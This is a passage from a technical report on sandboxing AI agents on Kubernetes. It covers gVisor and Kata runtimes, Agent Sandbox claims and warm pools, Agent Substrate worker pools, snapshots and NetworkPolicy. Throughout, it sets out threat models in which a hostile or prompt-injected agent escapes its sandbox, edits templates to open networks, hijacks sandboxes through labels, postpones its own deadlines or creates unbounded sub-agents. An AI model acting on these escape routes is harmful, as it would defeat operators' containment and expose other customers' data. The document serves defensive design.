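Operators usually install these runtimes on only some of their nodes. According to Solace's *Sandbox Pod Runtimes*, a sandboxed pod therefore needs a node selector as well as a RuntimeClass, so that it runs on a node with the right software. Operators often also taint those nodes to keep other pods off them, in which case the sandboxed pod needs a matching toleration. A RuntimeClass can supply both the selector and the tolerations. It can also declare the runtime's own memory and processor use, which Kubernetes counts when it schedules the pod and checks quotas.

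Dedicated nodes limit the damage if the isolation fails. Code that takes over a node can use the credentials and data of every pod on it. If the node runs only ag个ents' sandboxes without ServiceAccount tokens, the code gets much less than it would on a node that also runs a payment service. The node's own credentials still need tight limits, because the code gets those as well.

### Managed runtimes at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

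All three large cloud providers now offer a managed runtime with a separate kernel. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* lists two types for GKE, its Kubernetes service: `gvisor` and `microvm`, a small virtual machine with few virtual devices. Operators can therefore choose between gVisor's lower start-up overhead and a virtual machine's stronger boundary without installing either themselves.

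Microsoft's service, AKS, offers Kata under the name Pod Sandboxing. Kubernetes' *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS* explains that it works only on nodes that run Azure Linux and support nested virtualisation. Microsoft's version 3 to 5 D-series machines qualify, but its B-series and most Arm machines do not. Kubernetes sizes the virtual machine from the containers' requests and limits, so a pod without them may run out of memory. The example's set-up commands still register Pod Sandboxing as a preview feature, so operators should check its support status before relying on it.

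Amazon launched Nitro Sandboxes for its Kubernetes service, EKS, on 9 November 2026, according to Cross's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (2026). Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper, which says that EKS has no managed option, is therefore out of date on this point. Each pod that selects the new runtime gets its own Firecracker virtual machine, at no charge beyond the cost of the node. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists the main restrictions. Sandboxes can't use graphics processors directly, a node can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and machines whose processors run two threads per core provide only half their computing power.

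Amazon's customers can still install a runtime themselves. An example for Agent Sandbox on EKS creates a separate group of nodes with gVisor. Installing the runtime gives operators more choice, but they also have to patch it.

### Starting containers inside a sandbox

Coding agents often try to start containers, because many projects use Docker to run their tests. In a well-restricted pod, this fails because the `docker` command has no Docker service to connect to. If the agent installs one, the service can't mount file systems or set up networks, because the pod has no Linux capabilities.

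Two common workarounds defeat the isolation. One is to give the pod access to the host's Docker socket, the file programs use to send commands to the Docker service. Containers started through the socket run beside the pod instead of inside it, so the pod's limits and chosen runtime don't apply to them, and the API server has no record of them. The other is to run the pod in privileged mode on an ordinary runtime.

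OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, runs each session with Sysbox on a dedicated group of nodes. Sysbox uses user namespaces and a modified view of system files, so Docker can run inside a container without administrator rights on the host. Sysbox is more convenient than a virtual machine, but the sandbox still shares the host's kernel.

In a Kata virtual machine, Docker can have administrator rights over the guest kernel without having them over the host kernel. If the pod is privileged, the operator has to make sure that the runtime doesn't pass it the host's devices. The Restricted Pod Security Standard rejects privileged pods whatever their runtime. gVisor can also run Docker if the pod has some extra capabilities. The simplest alternative is a broker that creates a separate pod for each container the agent needs, so that the API server can check each pod.

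### Separating a sub-agent from its parent

On Kubernetes, Kata starts one virtual machine per pod and gVisor starts one Sentry per pod, so containers in the same pod share a kernel. Putting an agent and its tools in separate containers protects the agent's share of memory, but a tool that takes over the pod's kernel can also take over the agent.

A sub-agent that runs as a process in its parent's container has even less separation. It normally runs as the same user, with the same files, credentials and network address. Either agent can change the other's files or stop its processes, so an attacker who controls one can probably control both.

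Running each agent in a separate pod gives each its own kernel but takes longer to start. In the earlier example of a 40-agent tree, four pods start one after another on the path from the first agent to a leaf. At the speeds Moore and Zenla measured, this would take 2.3 seconds with ordinary containers, 2.7 with gVisor and 7.6 with Kata, not counting the time Kubernetes needs to schedule the pods. Starting sandboxes in advance can avoid most of this delay.

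A nested sandbox inside the pod is faster. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a design for confining single processes without administrator rights, with a target startup time of under 10 milliseconds. It argues that setting up a container is excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. The design can also give the stages of a task different permissions, so that the stage that reads untrusted text can't do what the planning stage can.

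The nested processes still share the pod's kernel. A parent that sets up its child's sandbox also decides how strict it is, so the sandbox can protect an honest parent from a hostile child, but it can't protect a child whose parent is hostile. *Sandlock* also depends on Linux features that gVisor may not provide, so operators who want to combine them should test them together.

### When an agent's tools are ordinary web services

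Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, argues that sandboxing has little meaning for shared agents, which an organisation builds for a specific task and runs as a service. The model only turns text into other text. It acts only through tools, which are typically web services that companies already know how to secure. By contrast, it says, agents on a developer's own computer have broad access to files, commands and networks and do benefit from a sandbox.

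A stronger runtime adds little for an agent whose tools only look up orders and send messages, because it would not stop the agent from sending the wrong message. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) points out that isolation does not control how an agent uses a tool that is already inside the boundary. The operator would do better to spend the effort on permissions and on checking each tool call.

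The argument no longer applies once a tool runs code the agent wrote. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but cannot see or control the processes the call starts. An attacker can therefore use an approved tool to start a forbidden one. NVIDIA recommends controls in the operating system, which cover every process, and a sandbox kernel separate from the host's. Octopus Deploy's examples include sandboxes for tools that run code, so it disagrees with NVIDIA mostly about agents without such tools.

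Engineers who work on isolation disagree about whether agents that only summarise text need a sandbox. At an April 2026 panel reported by Superuser, Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, said standard containers may be fine for such agents. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA, who helps lead the Kata project, replied in effect that any workload an operator doesn't fully trust belongs in a sandbox, since even a summarising agent can receive malicious instructions or load compromised software. Kaiser's rule is safer, but an ordinary container with tight restrictions is a reasonable choice for an agent that has no way to run code, because an attacker would first need a flaw in the agent's own software.

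The operator also has to ensure that the agent can't become able to run code later. KubeIntellect, for example, tested the tools it wrote inside its own process, so a sandbox around the new code has to contain the whole assistant, including any credentials it holds. Running the new tools in a separate pod would prevent them from accessing those credentials.

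## Agent Sandbox, an interface for creating isolated environments on demand

An agent that runs its code in a separate pod needs a way to request that pod. Agent Sandbox gives Kubernetes a standard set of objects for these requests. It belongs to SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group responsible for application workloads, and launched at KubeCon in Atlanta in November 2025.

Google's launch announcement, *Unleashing autonomous AI agents*, gave three reasons for the project: agents run code that nobody has checked, they make many short tool calls that a slow start would delay, and operators of large platforms want tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. The Kubernetes project adds that existing Kubernetes objects suit agents badly, because an agent's environment is usually a single pod that keeps its files and sits idle for hours. An operator can approximate this environment by combining a single-pod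 StatefulSet, a network name and a disk, but then has to manage all three for every agent.

Agent Sandbox had reached v0.1.1 by February 2026 and v0.4.3 by 1 May, according to Kuo's *Agent Sandbox updates* (2026). The release candidate for v0.5.0 moved the API from v1alpha1 to v1beta1 and changed several fields in ways that broke older configurations. In late November 2026, the project's overview listed 1.0.2 as the version to install, with the API still at v1beta1. Google's managed version of the controller still uses v1alpha1.

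### Four objects and who writes them

A Sandbox describes one pod, its disks, and whether it should be running or suspended. A SandboxTemplate holds a reusable pod specification and network rules. A SandboxWarmPool keeps a chosen number of sandboxes from one template running before anyone needs them, and a SandboxClaim is a request for one sandbox from a pool.

| Object | Who should write it | What a hostile agent could do by writing it |
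|---|---|---|
| SandboxTemplate | Administrator | Choose the runtime, ServiceAccount and Secrets of future sandboxes, and loosen the network rules of running ones |
| SandboxWarmPool | Administrator, or an autoscaler that adjusts its size | Fill the cluster with idle pods |
| SandboxClaim | Agent, agent framework or dispatcher | Take sandboxes from any pool in the namespace and keep them |
| Sandbox | Agent Sandbox controller | Run any pod specification that the admission rules accept |

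According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, the controller creates one NetworkPolicy per template, and a change to the template's network rules takes effect in every sandbox created from it. An agent with permission to edit the template could therefore open the network for other agents' sandboxes as well as its own, which is the risk the table's first row lists for sandboxes that are already running.

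Changes to the pod specification spread much more slowly. By default, a pool keeps its idle sandboxes when the template changes and replaces each one only after an agent claims it or somebody deletes it. If an administrator switches a template from ordinary containers to gVisor, the next few agents may still get ordinary containers. Setting the pool's update strategy to `Recreate` makes the controller replace idle sandboxes immediately, but claimed sandboxes stay as they are.

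### One claim from request to deletion

Suppose an administrator writes a template for running Python and a pool that keeps five sandboxes ready. The pool's controller creates five Sandbox objects, and the Sandbox controller creates a pod for each. An agent then creates a claim that names the pool and sets a deadline one hour away. The API server checks the agent's permissions, applies the admission rules and stores the claim.

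Next, the claim controller picks a ready sandbox and makes the claim its owner. The pool stops managing that sandbox and starts a replacement. The controller writes the sandbox's name and network address into the claim's status, where the agent can read them.

The agent can send commands straight to the pod or through the Sandbox Router, a proxy that forwards requests to sandboxes. The v0.5.0 release candidate fixed flaws caused by the router forwarding requests without authentication, but the token check it added is optional. Operators should turn the check on, because otherwise a program that can reach the router and knows a sandbox's ID may be able to send commands to that sandbox.

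At the deadline, the controller deletes the Sandbox and its pod. The agent can also delete the claim earlier, which has the same effect.

### What an agent can change through a claim

In a claim, an agent can set the pool, the deadline, environment variables, extra disks, and the pod's labels and annotations. The claim has no field for the image, the runtime or the ServiceAccount.

Agent Sandbox rejects claims that set environment variables or disks unless the template explicitly allows each of them. Without this restriction, a claim could set an environment variable in any container in the template, including a trusted helper that runs beside the code the agent already controls. A hostile agent could use this to send the helper's traffic through its own proxy.

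Disks carry a bigger risk. The claim includes a full Kubernetes disk request, which can be used to copy an existing disk in the same namespace if the storage system supports cloning. An agent with this right might copy another agent's files. Few agents need it, so the default suits most templates.

Before v0.5.0, the label field allowed a more direct attack. Users could override labels that the controller reserves for itself, which could let them hijack sandboxes or redirect traffic, according to the release notes. The controller now rejects those labels and accepts custom ones only under domains on an administrator's list. It also used to adopt pods that belonged to no other object. It now adopts only pods with a label that marks them as adoptable, although an agent with permission to create pods could presumably add that label.

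### How much time a pool saves

Kubernetes estimates that starting a new pod adds about a second, and Google's announcement puts start-up with a pool below one second, which together suggest a modest saving. Agent Sandbox's *Documentation* describes a larger one, with start-up in milliseconds. None of the three sources specifies the hardware, the runtime or the number of simultaneous claims. A pool saves more time when isolation is stronger, because Kata's virtual machines start more slowly than ordinary containers. It also means the agent doesn't have to wait while a machine downloads the image.

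Agent Sandbox's load test sets a target maximum delay of one second at the median and 90th percentile, and five seconds at the 99th percentile. By default, the test creates 1,000 claims at up to 1,000 per second, repeats this ten times, and keeps a pool of 1,000 sandboxes. It uses ordinary containers unless the operator chooses another runtime. The v0.5.0 notes report up to a fourfold reduction in the 99th-percentile delay for simultaneous claims, but give no absolute times.

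One measure of the delay starts when the API server receives the claim, and another starts when the claim controller first detects it. The second is easier to collect but leaves out the time the request spends in the API server, including any admission webhooks. A platform with slow admission checks could therefore look fast on the second measure even if its agents wait a long time.

### The cost of idle sandboxes

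A pool helps only while it has sandboxes left. If agents claim λ sandboxes per second and each replacement takes *s* seconds to become ready, on average λ × *s* sandboxes are missing from the pool. With five claims per second and three seconds per replacement, that is 15 sandboxes, so a pool of 15 would often be empty. The load test's pool of 1,000 has a similar problem after each burst, because refilling it takes 12 to 14 seconds at the project's maximum of 70 to 85 new sandboxes per second.

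Trees of agents produce this kind of burst. In the earlier example of a 40-agent tree, 27 leaves may request sandboxes at almost the same time. To serve them all, a pool must hold 27 idle sandboxes. At half a processor and 1 GiB of memory each, these sandboxes reserve 13.5 processors and 27 GiB.

Pools also fit poorly with giving each tree its own namespace. A claim refers to a pool by name only, so the pool has to be in the claim's namespace, and each tree would need its own pool. A hundred trees with five idle sandboxes each would reserve 250 processors and 500 GiB. The operator could instead put all the sandboxes in one namespace and let a broker count how many each tree uses, but then each tree's limit would depend on the broker instead of the API server. For long tasks, where a second or two of start-up hardly matters, I would drop the pool and keep the separate namespaces.

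### Giving a running pod to a particular agent

Sandboxes in a pool start before they are assigned to an agent. Kubernetes fixes a pod's ServiceAccount and environment variables when it creates the pod, so every sandbox in a pool has the same ones. This makes it hard to follow CNCF's advice to give each agent instance its own identity. If a claim sets an environment variable, the controller has to start a new pod, so the pool saves the agent no time.

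Kubernetes can change a running pod's labels and annotations, and Agent Sandbox lets a claim add labels and annotations that programs inside the sandbox can read. These work well for passing on a session number, but they are not credentials. Whoever writes the claim chooses their values, so a hostile parent agent could label its child's sandbox with another agent's name.

The controller also records the claim's name and UID on the pod. The UID is more trustworthy because the API server generates it. When a request arrives from a sandbox, a trusted service can look up the pod by the request's source address, read the UID and find the claim. This identifies only the sandbox as a whole, so the service can't distinguish between two agents that share it.

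### Pausing, resuming and deleting a sandbox

A program pauses a sandbox by setting the sandbox's operating mode to `Suspended`. This deletes the pod, so only the files on the sandbox's disks survive, although the Kubernetes project says that agents can resume exactly where they left off. Google's service can also save a pod's memory in a snapshot, and Agent Sandbox's Python library supports these snapshots.

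Automatic resumption is less certain. The project's *Documentation* lists resuming on an incoming network connection as a built-in feature, but its overview describes it as a desired characteristic. Operators should test it on their own version before relying on it.

Restoring an environment can also make an agent repeat an action. Suppose an agent issues a refund and its node fails before the agent saves the result. The restored agent has no record of the refund and may issue it again. In *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run*, Fussell (2026) argues that agents need durable execution, in which a separate system records each completed step so that a restarted program can skip it. Fussell works on Dapr, an open-source project that offers durable execution, but the problem exists whichever product an operator uses. Even durable execution leaves a short gap between an action and its record,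 so the service that pays refunds should also reject duplicates.

A claim can set an absolute deadline for deleting the sandbox, a time to wait after the sandbox finishes, or both. Only the deadline works against a hostile agent, which can keep a process running so that the sandbox never finishes. An honest agent can cause the same problem by accident, because Kubernetes restarts a container whenever it exits unless the pod specification sets a different restart policy. Agent Sandbox warns that a sandbox whose containers restart this way may run indefinitely.

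A claim without a deadline never expires, so the operator needs an admission rule that requires a deadline and caps it. Agents shouldn't have permission to update claims, since they could postpone their own deadlines. By default, when a claim expires, the controller deletes the pod but keeps the claim as a record. If the namespace has a quota on claims, these records count toward it, and eventually the API server rejects new claims even though no sandbox is running. Setting the shutdown policy to `Delete` avoids this.

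### State that survives a session

The cleanest approach is to delete each sandbox after one session. But many agents benefit from keeping state between sessions, because reinstalling packages and downloading code again takes time. The risk is that harmful files also remain on the disk. If an agent follows instructions on a malicious web page and installs a bad package on Monday, it may run that package on Tuesday, in a session where it never visited the page. A memory snapshot can also preserve a hostile process.

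Agent Sandbox's *Dynamic Storage Late-Binding for GKE Sandbox Warm Pools* describes three ways to attach storage to sandboxes from a pool. An agent can have a private directory, several agents can write to one shared directory, or each can read a common base and write its changes to separate temporary storage. Shared writing is the riskiest, because one compromised agent can plant files for all the others. The read-only base keeps most of the speed advantage of reuse, and each agent's changes are deleted with its pod. Whoever prepares the base still has to check it, since a bad file there reaches every agent.

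### Anthropic's self-hosted agents

Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* shows how these parts work together. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the agent loop runs on Anthropic's computers, which hold the model, the conversation and a queue of work. A customer can run the tool calls in its own cluster, for example to let the agent work with the customer's files there.

A small program in the cluster, the dispatcher, polls the queue. When a session needs a place to run tools, the dispatcher creates a claim and gets a sandbox from the pool. A worker program in the sandbox waits for a message on a network port. The dispatcher sends it the session's number, and the worker then downloads the agent's skills, runs each tool call and returns the results to Anthropic. When the session goes idle, the worker exits, the controller deletes the sandbox and the pool starts a replacement. Another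 program watches the queue and adjusts the pool's size.

In the sample code, the dispatcher's message contains no password, so another pod could assign the sandbox to a session of its choice unless a network rule admits traffic only from the dispatcher.

Anthropic's simpler set-up runs several long-lived workers, and all sessions on the same worker share a directory. The sandbox version is clearly better because it gives each session a new pod without a ServiceAccount token. However, two details of the example cast doubt on the documentation's stronger claim that the damage from any one sandbox is limited to a single session.

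The environment key is a credential for Anthropic's service that covers a whole environment rather than one session. The dispatcher uses an environment key to collect work, and each sandbox also contains one. Hostile code in a sandbox could probably read the key and, unless Anthropic restricts its use, collect work that belongs to other sessions. A separate environment for each customer would limit this.

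The other is the storage for finished work. The pod mounts this storage at a fixed path before it has a session, and the worker later creates a link to the session's subdirectory. The link doesn't restrict access, so if the pod's mount covers the whole store, code in the sandbox can ignore the link and open other sessions' directories. Attaching a private directory after the session is known would prevent this.

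The API server receives one claim per session, which the dispatcher labels with the session's number. The API server receives no information about the model's decisions or about any sub-agents that exist only at Anthropic. Deleting the claim stops the tools but not the agent loop, which may queue more work.

### What Agent Sandbox enforces and what it delegates

According to the project, Agent Sandbox is an orchestrator that leaves isolation to the container runtime. The shortest example in its documentation defines a Sandbox object with only a name and an image. On an ordinary cluster, this creates a regular container that shares the host's kernel.

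| Protection | What provides it | What happens if the administrator sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate kernel | A runtime such as gVisor or Kata | The sandbox shares the host's kernel |
| Network limits | The cluster's network plug-in, using a policy from the controller | Sandboxes from a template get a default policy; Sandboxes that a user writes directly get none |
| No ServiceAccount token | The controller's default for templates | Sandboxes from a template get no token; others normally do |
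| Processor and memory limits | The node's kernel | No limit, unless the namespace has defaults |
| Deadline | The Agent Sandbox controller | The sandbox never expires |
| Number of sandboxes | The API server, through a ResourceQuota | No limit |

The controller itself mostly provides safe defaults and reliable clean-up, and the defaults apply in full only to sandboxes created from templates. This is another reason to let agents write claims but not Sandboxes. Google's managed version supplies gVisor nodes and an admission policy that requires them, but administrators who install the open-source version must provide both themselves.

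### Sandboxes that create sandboxes

The v1beta1 objects have no field for a parent agent, nesting depth or a maximum number of descendants. If an agent in one sandbox obtains a second sandbox for a sub-agent, the API server stores two unrelated claims, and deleting the first claim leaves the second sandbox running.

The defaults make it difficult for an agent inside a sandbox to create more sandboxes. A sandbox created from a template has no token for the API server, and its default network policy blocks the cluster's internal addresses. An agent loop that runs outside the sandbox and has permission to create sandbox claims faces neither obstacle, so only quotas limit how many sandboxes it creates.

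To give sub-agents their own sandboxes, an operator can have a broker create each claim and record its depth in the tree, which avoids the weakness in Orka's depth limit. The broker can use the UID on the calling pod to find the parent's claim, then set that claim as the owner of the child's claim. Kubernetes deletes an object after its owner in the same namespace is deleted, so deleting the first agent's claim in the 40-agent tree would eventually remove the other 39 sandboxes. Agents must not have permission to write claims, or they could create claims without an owner.

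Under the default shutdown policy, the controller deletes the parent's pod when its deadline passes but keeps its claim. The children keep running because the claim that owns them still exists. The broker should set the policy to `Delete` on every claim and give no child a later deadline than its parent.

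## Agent Substrate, in which many agents share a pool of pods

Agent Substrate keeps a small pool of pods running and moves a much larger number of agents in and out of them, whereas Agent Sandbox gives each isolated environment its own pod. Google introduced Agent Substrate on 20 May 2026, alongside the general release of its managed Agent Sandbox (Royal and Hockin, 2026, *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*).

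### Whether each agent needs its own pod

The case for one pod per agent is that most Kubernetes controls apply to pods. If each agent has its own pod, an operator can give it its own ServiceAccount, memory limit and network rules, and can stop it by deleting the pod.

The case against giving each session its own pod is mostly about efficiency. An article on DZone argues that a pod is a poor match for what a user cares about, such as one coding session, because sessions wait far more than they compute. The guide to Substrate from kagent, an open-source framework for running agents on Kubernetes, lists three problems with this approach. Idle pods hold processor time and memory, the API server and etcd were not built for millions of sessions, and scheduling a pod and downloading its image takes seconds.

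Agent Substrate is meant to free an idle agent's resources, keep its memory contents and still resume it quickly. Agent Sandbox's suspension and warm pools do only part of this.

The two sides disagree about whether the isolation boundary has to be a pod, but neither proposes giving up isolation. Brandon Royal, who manages Google's agent infrastructure products, says in an interview reported in *Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026) that every agent needs to be fully isolated.

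kagent has tried three answers. It first ran all its agents in one shared runtime, which was simple but gave Kubernetes only one pod and one identity to control. It then gave each agent its own pod and ServiceAccount, so that operators could scale, limit and authorise agents separately. That left many pods idle, and kagent now offers Substrate as an option because, according to kagent, one pool of workers can serve many more agents than a pod for each. The option needs kagent 0.9.7 or later, and the installation guide, kagent's *Agent Substrate*, uses Substrate 0.0.6, a version from well before the first stable release.

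### How an actor moves between workers

Substrate calls each agent session an actor and each pod in the pool a worker. An administrator creates a WorkerPool, which sets how many workers to run, and an ActorTemplate, which describes the container an actor starts from. InfoQ (2026) compares the worker to a node and the template to a pod specification, so Substrate is in effect a second scheduler on top of the Kubernetes one.

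When a user sends a message to an agent that has been idle for a day, Substrate's router receives it and finds that the actor is suspended. The control plane picks a free worker, and a program on that worker's node downloads the actor's snapshot, a saved copy of its memory and files. A supervisor inside the worker pod restores the snapshot in a gVisor sandbox or a small virtual machine, and the router passes the message to the actor. When the agent goes idle again, the supervisor saves a new snapshot, the program on the node uploads it to storage, and the worker is free for another actor.

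If no worker is free, the router can hold the message until one is. Each worker runs one active actor at a time, so two agents never share a gVisor or guest kernel.

Agent Substrate's homepage gives a resume time below 500 milliseconds and a rate of more than 500 suspensions and resumptions per second, but no actor size for either figure. Size makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues measured Claude Code at about 185 MB when idle, which a 10-gigabit network link can carry in 0.15 seconds. Their medical-imaging task peaked at 4,060 MB, which would take 3.2 seconds. Snapshots are compressed, which shortens the transfer, but an agent suspended in the middle of a large job will probably still take more than half a second to resume.

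Suspending an agent isn't worthwhile during a short wait, such as a one-second model reply, because there is little time to save the agent, run another and restore the first. Suspension suits agents waiting for a person, who, as Royal says, might return in five minutes or five days.

### How many workers 1,000 sessions need

Suppose a platform has 1,000 open sessions, each active 5% of the time. On average, 50 sessions are active and need a worker, but with exactly 50 workers, at least one session would be waiting nearly half the time.

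If the sessions are independent, the number active at once follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. A pool three standard deviations above the average has about 70 workers.

| Workers | Share of the time when more sessions want to run than there are workers |
|---|---|
| 50 | 46% |
| 60 | 7% |
| 70 | 0.2% |

If each pod reserves half a processor and 1 GiB of memory, 1,000 separate pods would reserve 500 processors and 1,000 GiB, while 70 workers would reserve 35 processors and 70 GiB. The suspended sessions also take up storage, about 185 GB in total if each is the size of Claude Code at rest.

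These savings assume that agents are idle 95% of the time, which is an upper estimate for interactive agents, whose users read, think and leave. Agents that work through a queue of coding tasks have no such pauses. Wu and colleagues found that tools run for about 40% of the time an agent takes to complete a task, so 1,000 busy coding agents would need about 400 workers even if Substrate could suspend them during every model call.

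Substrate's best-known demonstration runs about 250 actors on eight workers, or about 31 per worker. The Stack's *With Agent Substrate, Google chases a Kubernetes moment for AI agents* reports a 97% improvement in hardware efficiency, which happens to match that ratio (8 is 3.2% of 250). But the actors are small web servers that keep a counter, so the demonstration shows that the switching works but provides little evidence of how idle real agents are. Substrate's homepage claims a more modest ten times the density of standard container runtimes.

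Sessions are not independent either. If activity doubles on a Monday morning, the average rises to 100 and 70 workers are far too few. An agent tree can also wake many actors at once, such as the 27 leaves in the earlier example.

A tree of agents could deadlock the pool, just as it can deadlock a quota, if parents waiting on their children occupy every worker and the router holds the requests to those children. Suspending the parents would let the children run, so an operator should test whether the platform suspends waiting parents before relying on Substrate for trees of agents.

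### What happens to Kubernetes' own controls

CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026) explains that worker pools and actor templates are Kubernetes objects, while workers and actors appear only in Substrate's own interface. Substrate keeps its record of actors in Valkey or Redis, two fast databases, according to kagent's guide. Creating an actor therefore sends no request to the Kubernetes API server. This avoids overloading the server, but it also means the server can't reject the creation of an actor.

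| Kubernetes control | What it covers under Substrate | What Substrate has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| ResourceQuota | Worker pods | A limit on actors for each user or tree |
| Admission rules | Worker pods and pools | Checks on each request to create an actor |
| ServiceAccount and RBAC | The worker pod | An identity and permissions for each actor |
| NetworkPolicy | The worker pod | Network rules for each actor |
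| Pod resource limits | The worker pod, and so whichever actor is running in it | Lower limits for particular actors |

Sharing pods weakens resource limits less than it weakens the other controls. Because a worker runs one actor at a time, a 1 GiB limit on the pod also limits the actor. The pool's size also caps how many actors can run at once. With 70 workers, a runaway tree can have thousands of actors, but only 70 can run at the same time. An autoscaler without a maximum weakens that cap, and one of Substrate's sample set-ups adds workers automatically as actors occupy the existing ones.

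Identifying agents is the control that carries over least well from Agent Sandbox to Substrate. With Agent Sandbox, a trusted service can look up a caller by its pod's network address. Under Substrate, that address belongs to the worker, which may have been running a different customer's agent a minute earlier. Deleting the worker pod also may not stop an agent for good, because the actor's record and last snapshot still exist and the next message may start it again on another worker.

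Admission rules can still check the ActorTemplate if it reaches the API server. In August 2026, Agent Substrate's README described a controller that handled templates as custom resources. The current instructions on the homepage use Substrate's own command, `kubectl ate create actor-template`, to create them. Operators need to know which method their version uses, because an admission rule for the custom resource would have no effect if templates are no longer created that way.

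A rule that requires the gVisor RuntimeClass also loses its purpose. Substrate's supervisor starts gVisor inside the worker pod, so the pod's runtime setting doesn't show how the actor is isolated. In CNCF's example, the template specifies the gVisor build and its hash.

### What Substrate enforces and what the operator adds

According to the homepage, every actor runs in its own sandbox, with separate processing, network and storage. Each actor has a short-lived identity certificate but holds no passwords or keys, because a gateway outside the sandbox adds them to approved requests. Actors can't contact each other directly or reach Substrate's control plane. Callers must authenticate at the router. Substrate blocks outgoing traffic unless a policy allows it, and clears a worker's local state between actors.

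These are better defaults than an ordinary pod has. Blocking the control plane is especially important for agent trees because a hostile agent can't request more actors directly. If a program outside the sandbox creates actors for agents, an agent can still trick it into creating too many. Neither the homepage nor the August README describes a limit on actors per tree or a record of which actor created which, so that program has to enforce the limit and keep the record.

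The operator also has to write the outgoing traffic policies, connect a secret store, choose which identity providers to trust, and decide what goes into each template. An actor with a broad traffic policy can send out anything it can read, however good its sandbox is.

Agent Substrate also lacks checks on individual tool calls. *Agent Substrate's Networking Layer is Built on Envoy*, which the gateway vendor Solo.io published before Substrate 1.0, points out that the router could deliver a request to the right actor but did not understand MCP. It could not, for example, allow an agent to read a ticket but forbid it to delete one. Solo.io sells software that does this, but its point holds for any router that uses only addresses.

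Parts of the security design are very recent. In June 2026 three contributors circulated a first threat model, which set out what the system trusts and which attacks it should withstand. Taufen (2026), one of the three, wrote in *Substrate Threat Model* that they had probably missed important things, "Maybe even really big things!" By August the README listed a threat model covering trust boundaries and known risks, and described a temporary component that issued certificates until Kubernetes provided its own.

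### What snapshots and reused workers put at risk

Substrate adds several programs that an operator has to trust: the control plane and its database, the router, the outgoing gateway, the program on each node and the supervisor in each worker. An attacker who could change the database might send one user's messages to another user's actor. The program on each node moves snapshots for whichever actors run there, so it may need access to many customers' snapshots.

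A snapshot contains everything the agent had in memory. Keeping keys out of the sandbox removes the most obvious secrets, but the snapshot still contains the conversation, customer records and any password the agent found in a file. Anyone who can read the storage can read these, and anyone who can write to it could plant code that runs when the actor resumes. In CNCF's example, the template sets the storage location, so an operator could give each customer a separate template and location, with separate permissions and encryption keys, and delete snapshots when sessions end.

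Patching gVisor may also be awkward. To fix a security flaw, the operator has to move suspended actors to a new version, and a snapshot from one version may not load in another. This is worth testing before the first urgent patch.

Reusing workers is the most serious change from running one pod per agent. Suppose a hostile actor escapes from gVisor into the worker pod and takes over the supervisor. With one pod per agent, the attacker controls only that agent's pod and has to break into the node to get further. With Substrate, the system places other actors in the compromised pod. In the example of 1,000 sessions, if each burst lasts 30 seconds, 70 workers handle 6,000 bursts an hour, or about 86 each. The attacker could therefore read the memory of up to 86 sessions an hour without attacking anything else. Clearing the worker between actors doesn't help if the attacker controls the program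 that does the clearing.

Giving each customer a separate pool limits this damage. Kubernetes namespaces don't separate pools automatically, since in one of Substrate's demonstrations two templates share a pool across three namespaces. If the 1,000 sessions belong to ten customers with 100 each, each customer needs 12 workers to run short as rarely as the shared pool of 70 did. That makes 120 workers, 50 more than the shared pool but 880 fewer than one pod per session. Replacing workers every hour or so would also limit how long an attacker could stay in one.

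Separate pools on Substrate seem worthwhile for a platform with thousands of mostly idle sessions. An operator with a few dozen agents would save little and give up controls that Kubernetes already provides, so one pod per agent remains the better choice at that scale.

### Governance and maturity

Going by its developers' descriptions, Substrate has matured quickly. At launch, The Stack quoted them as calling it "in VERY early development". The August README said that it was not ready for production and that its interfaces would almost certainly change. It also said that the project was not an officially supported Google product and was not covered by Google's bug bounty programme for open-source software.

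Bradstock (2026) announced version 1.0 on 5 November in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, together with general availability on Google's Kubernetes service. In October, CNCF had accepted the project and gVisor into its Sandbox, the entry level for young projects. Acceptance gives Substrate a neutral home but is not a security review. The current version needs Kubernetes 1.37 or later, which was released in August, so few operators can have run the two together for long.

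## Network policy for agents and the code they write

Runtimes such as gVisor and Kata limit an agent's access to the host's kernel, but code inside them can still send data to any address its pod can reach. Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb, popularised by Simon Willison and formalised by Meta, that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. An agent that reads logs or web pages can't avoid untrusted input and often needs sensitive data, so outside communication is usually the easiest to remove.

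### How a NetworkPolicy allows traffic

Unless an operator sets rules, every pod can connect to any address and accept connections from anywhere. A NetworkPolicy sets these rules for pods in one namespace, which it selects by label (a name and value attached to an object, such as `role: agent`). According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, once any policy selects a pod for egress (outgoing traffic), the pod can open only the connections that some policy allows. Ingress (incoming traffic) works the same way. For one pod to reach another, the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules must both allow the connection.

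A NetworkPolicy can only add to the traffic that other policies allow. If one policy lets a pod reach the agent gateway and another lets it reach a database, the pod can reach both, and no third policy can block either connection. Operators therefore begin with a default-deny policy, which selects every pod in the namespace and allows nothing, and then add policies for the traffic each kind of pod needs. The default-deny policy also blocks DNS, the service that turns hostnames into network addresses, so most pods need a rule that allows it.

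A rule identifies the other end of a connection by pod label, namespace label or address range. If a single entry contains both a namespace label and a pod label, a pod must match both. An extra hyphen splits them into two entries, which is an easy mistake to make, and the rule then admits every pod in the matching namespaces, plus any pod in the policy's own namespace with the pod label. Operators can select a particular namespace with the label `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, which Kubernetes sets and nobody can change.

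The API server stores these policies, and the network plug-in, the software that connects pods to each other, enforces them. If the plug-in doesn't support NetworkPolicy, the API server still accepts the object, but all traffic continues. An operator should therefore try a connection that the policy forbids from a test pod before relying on it.

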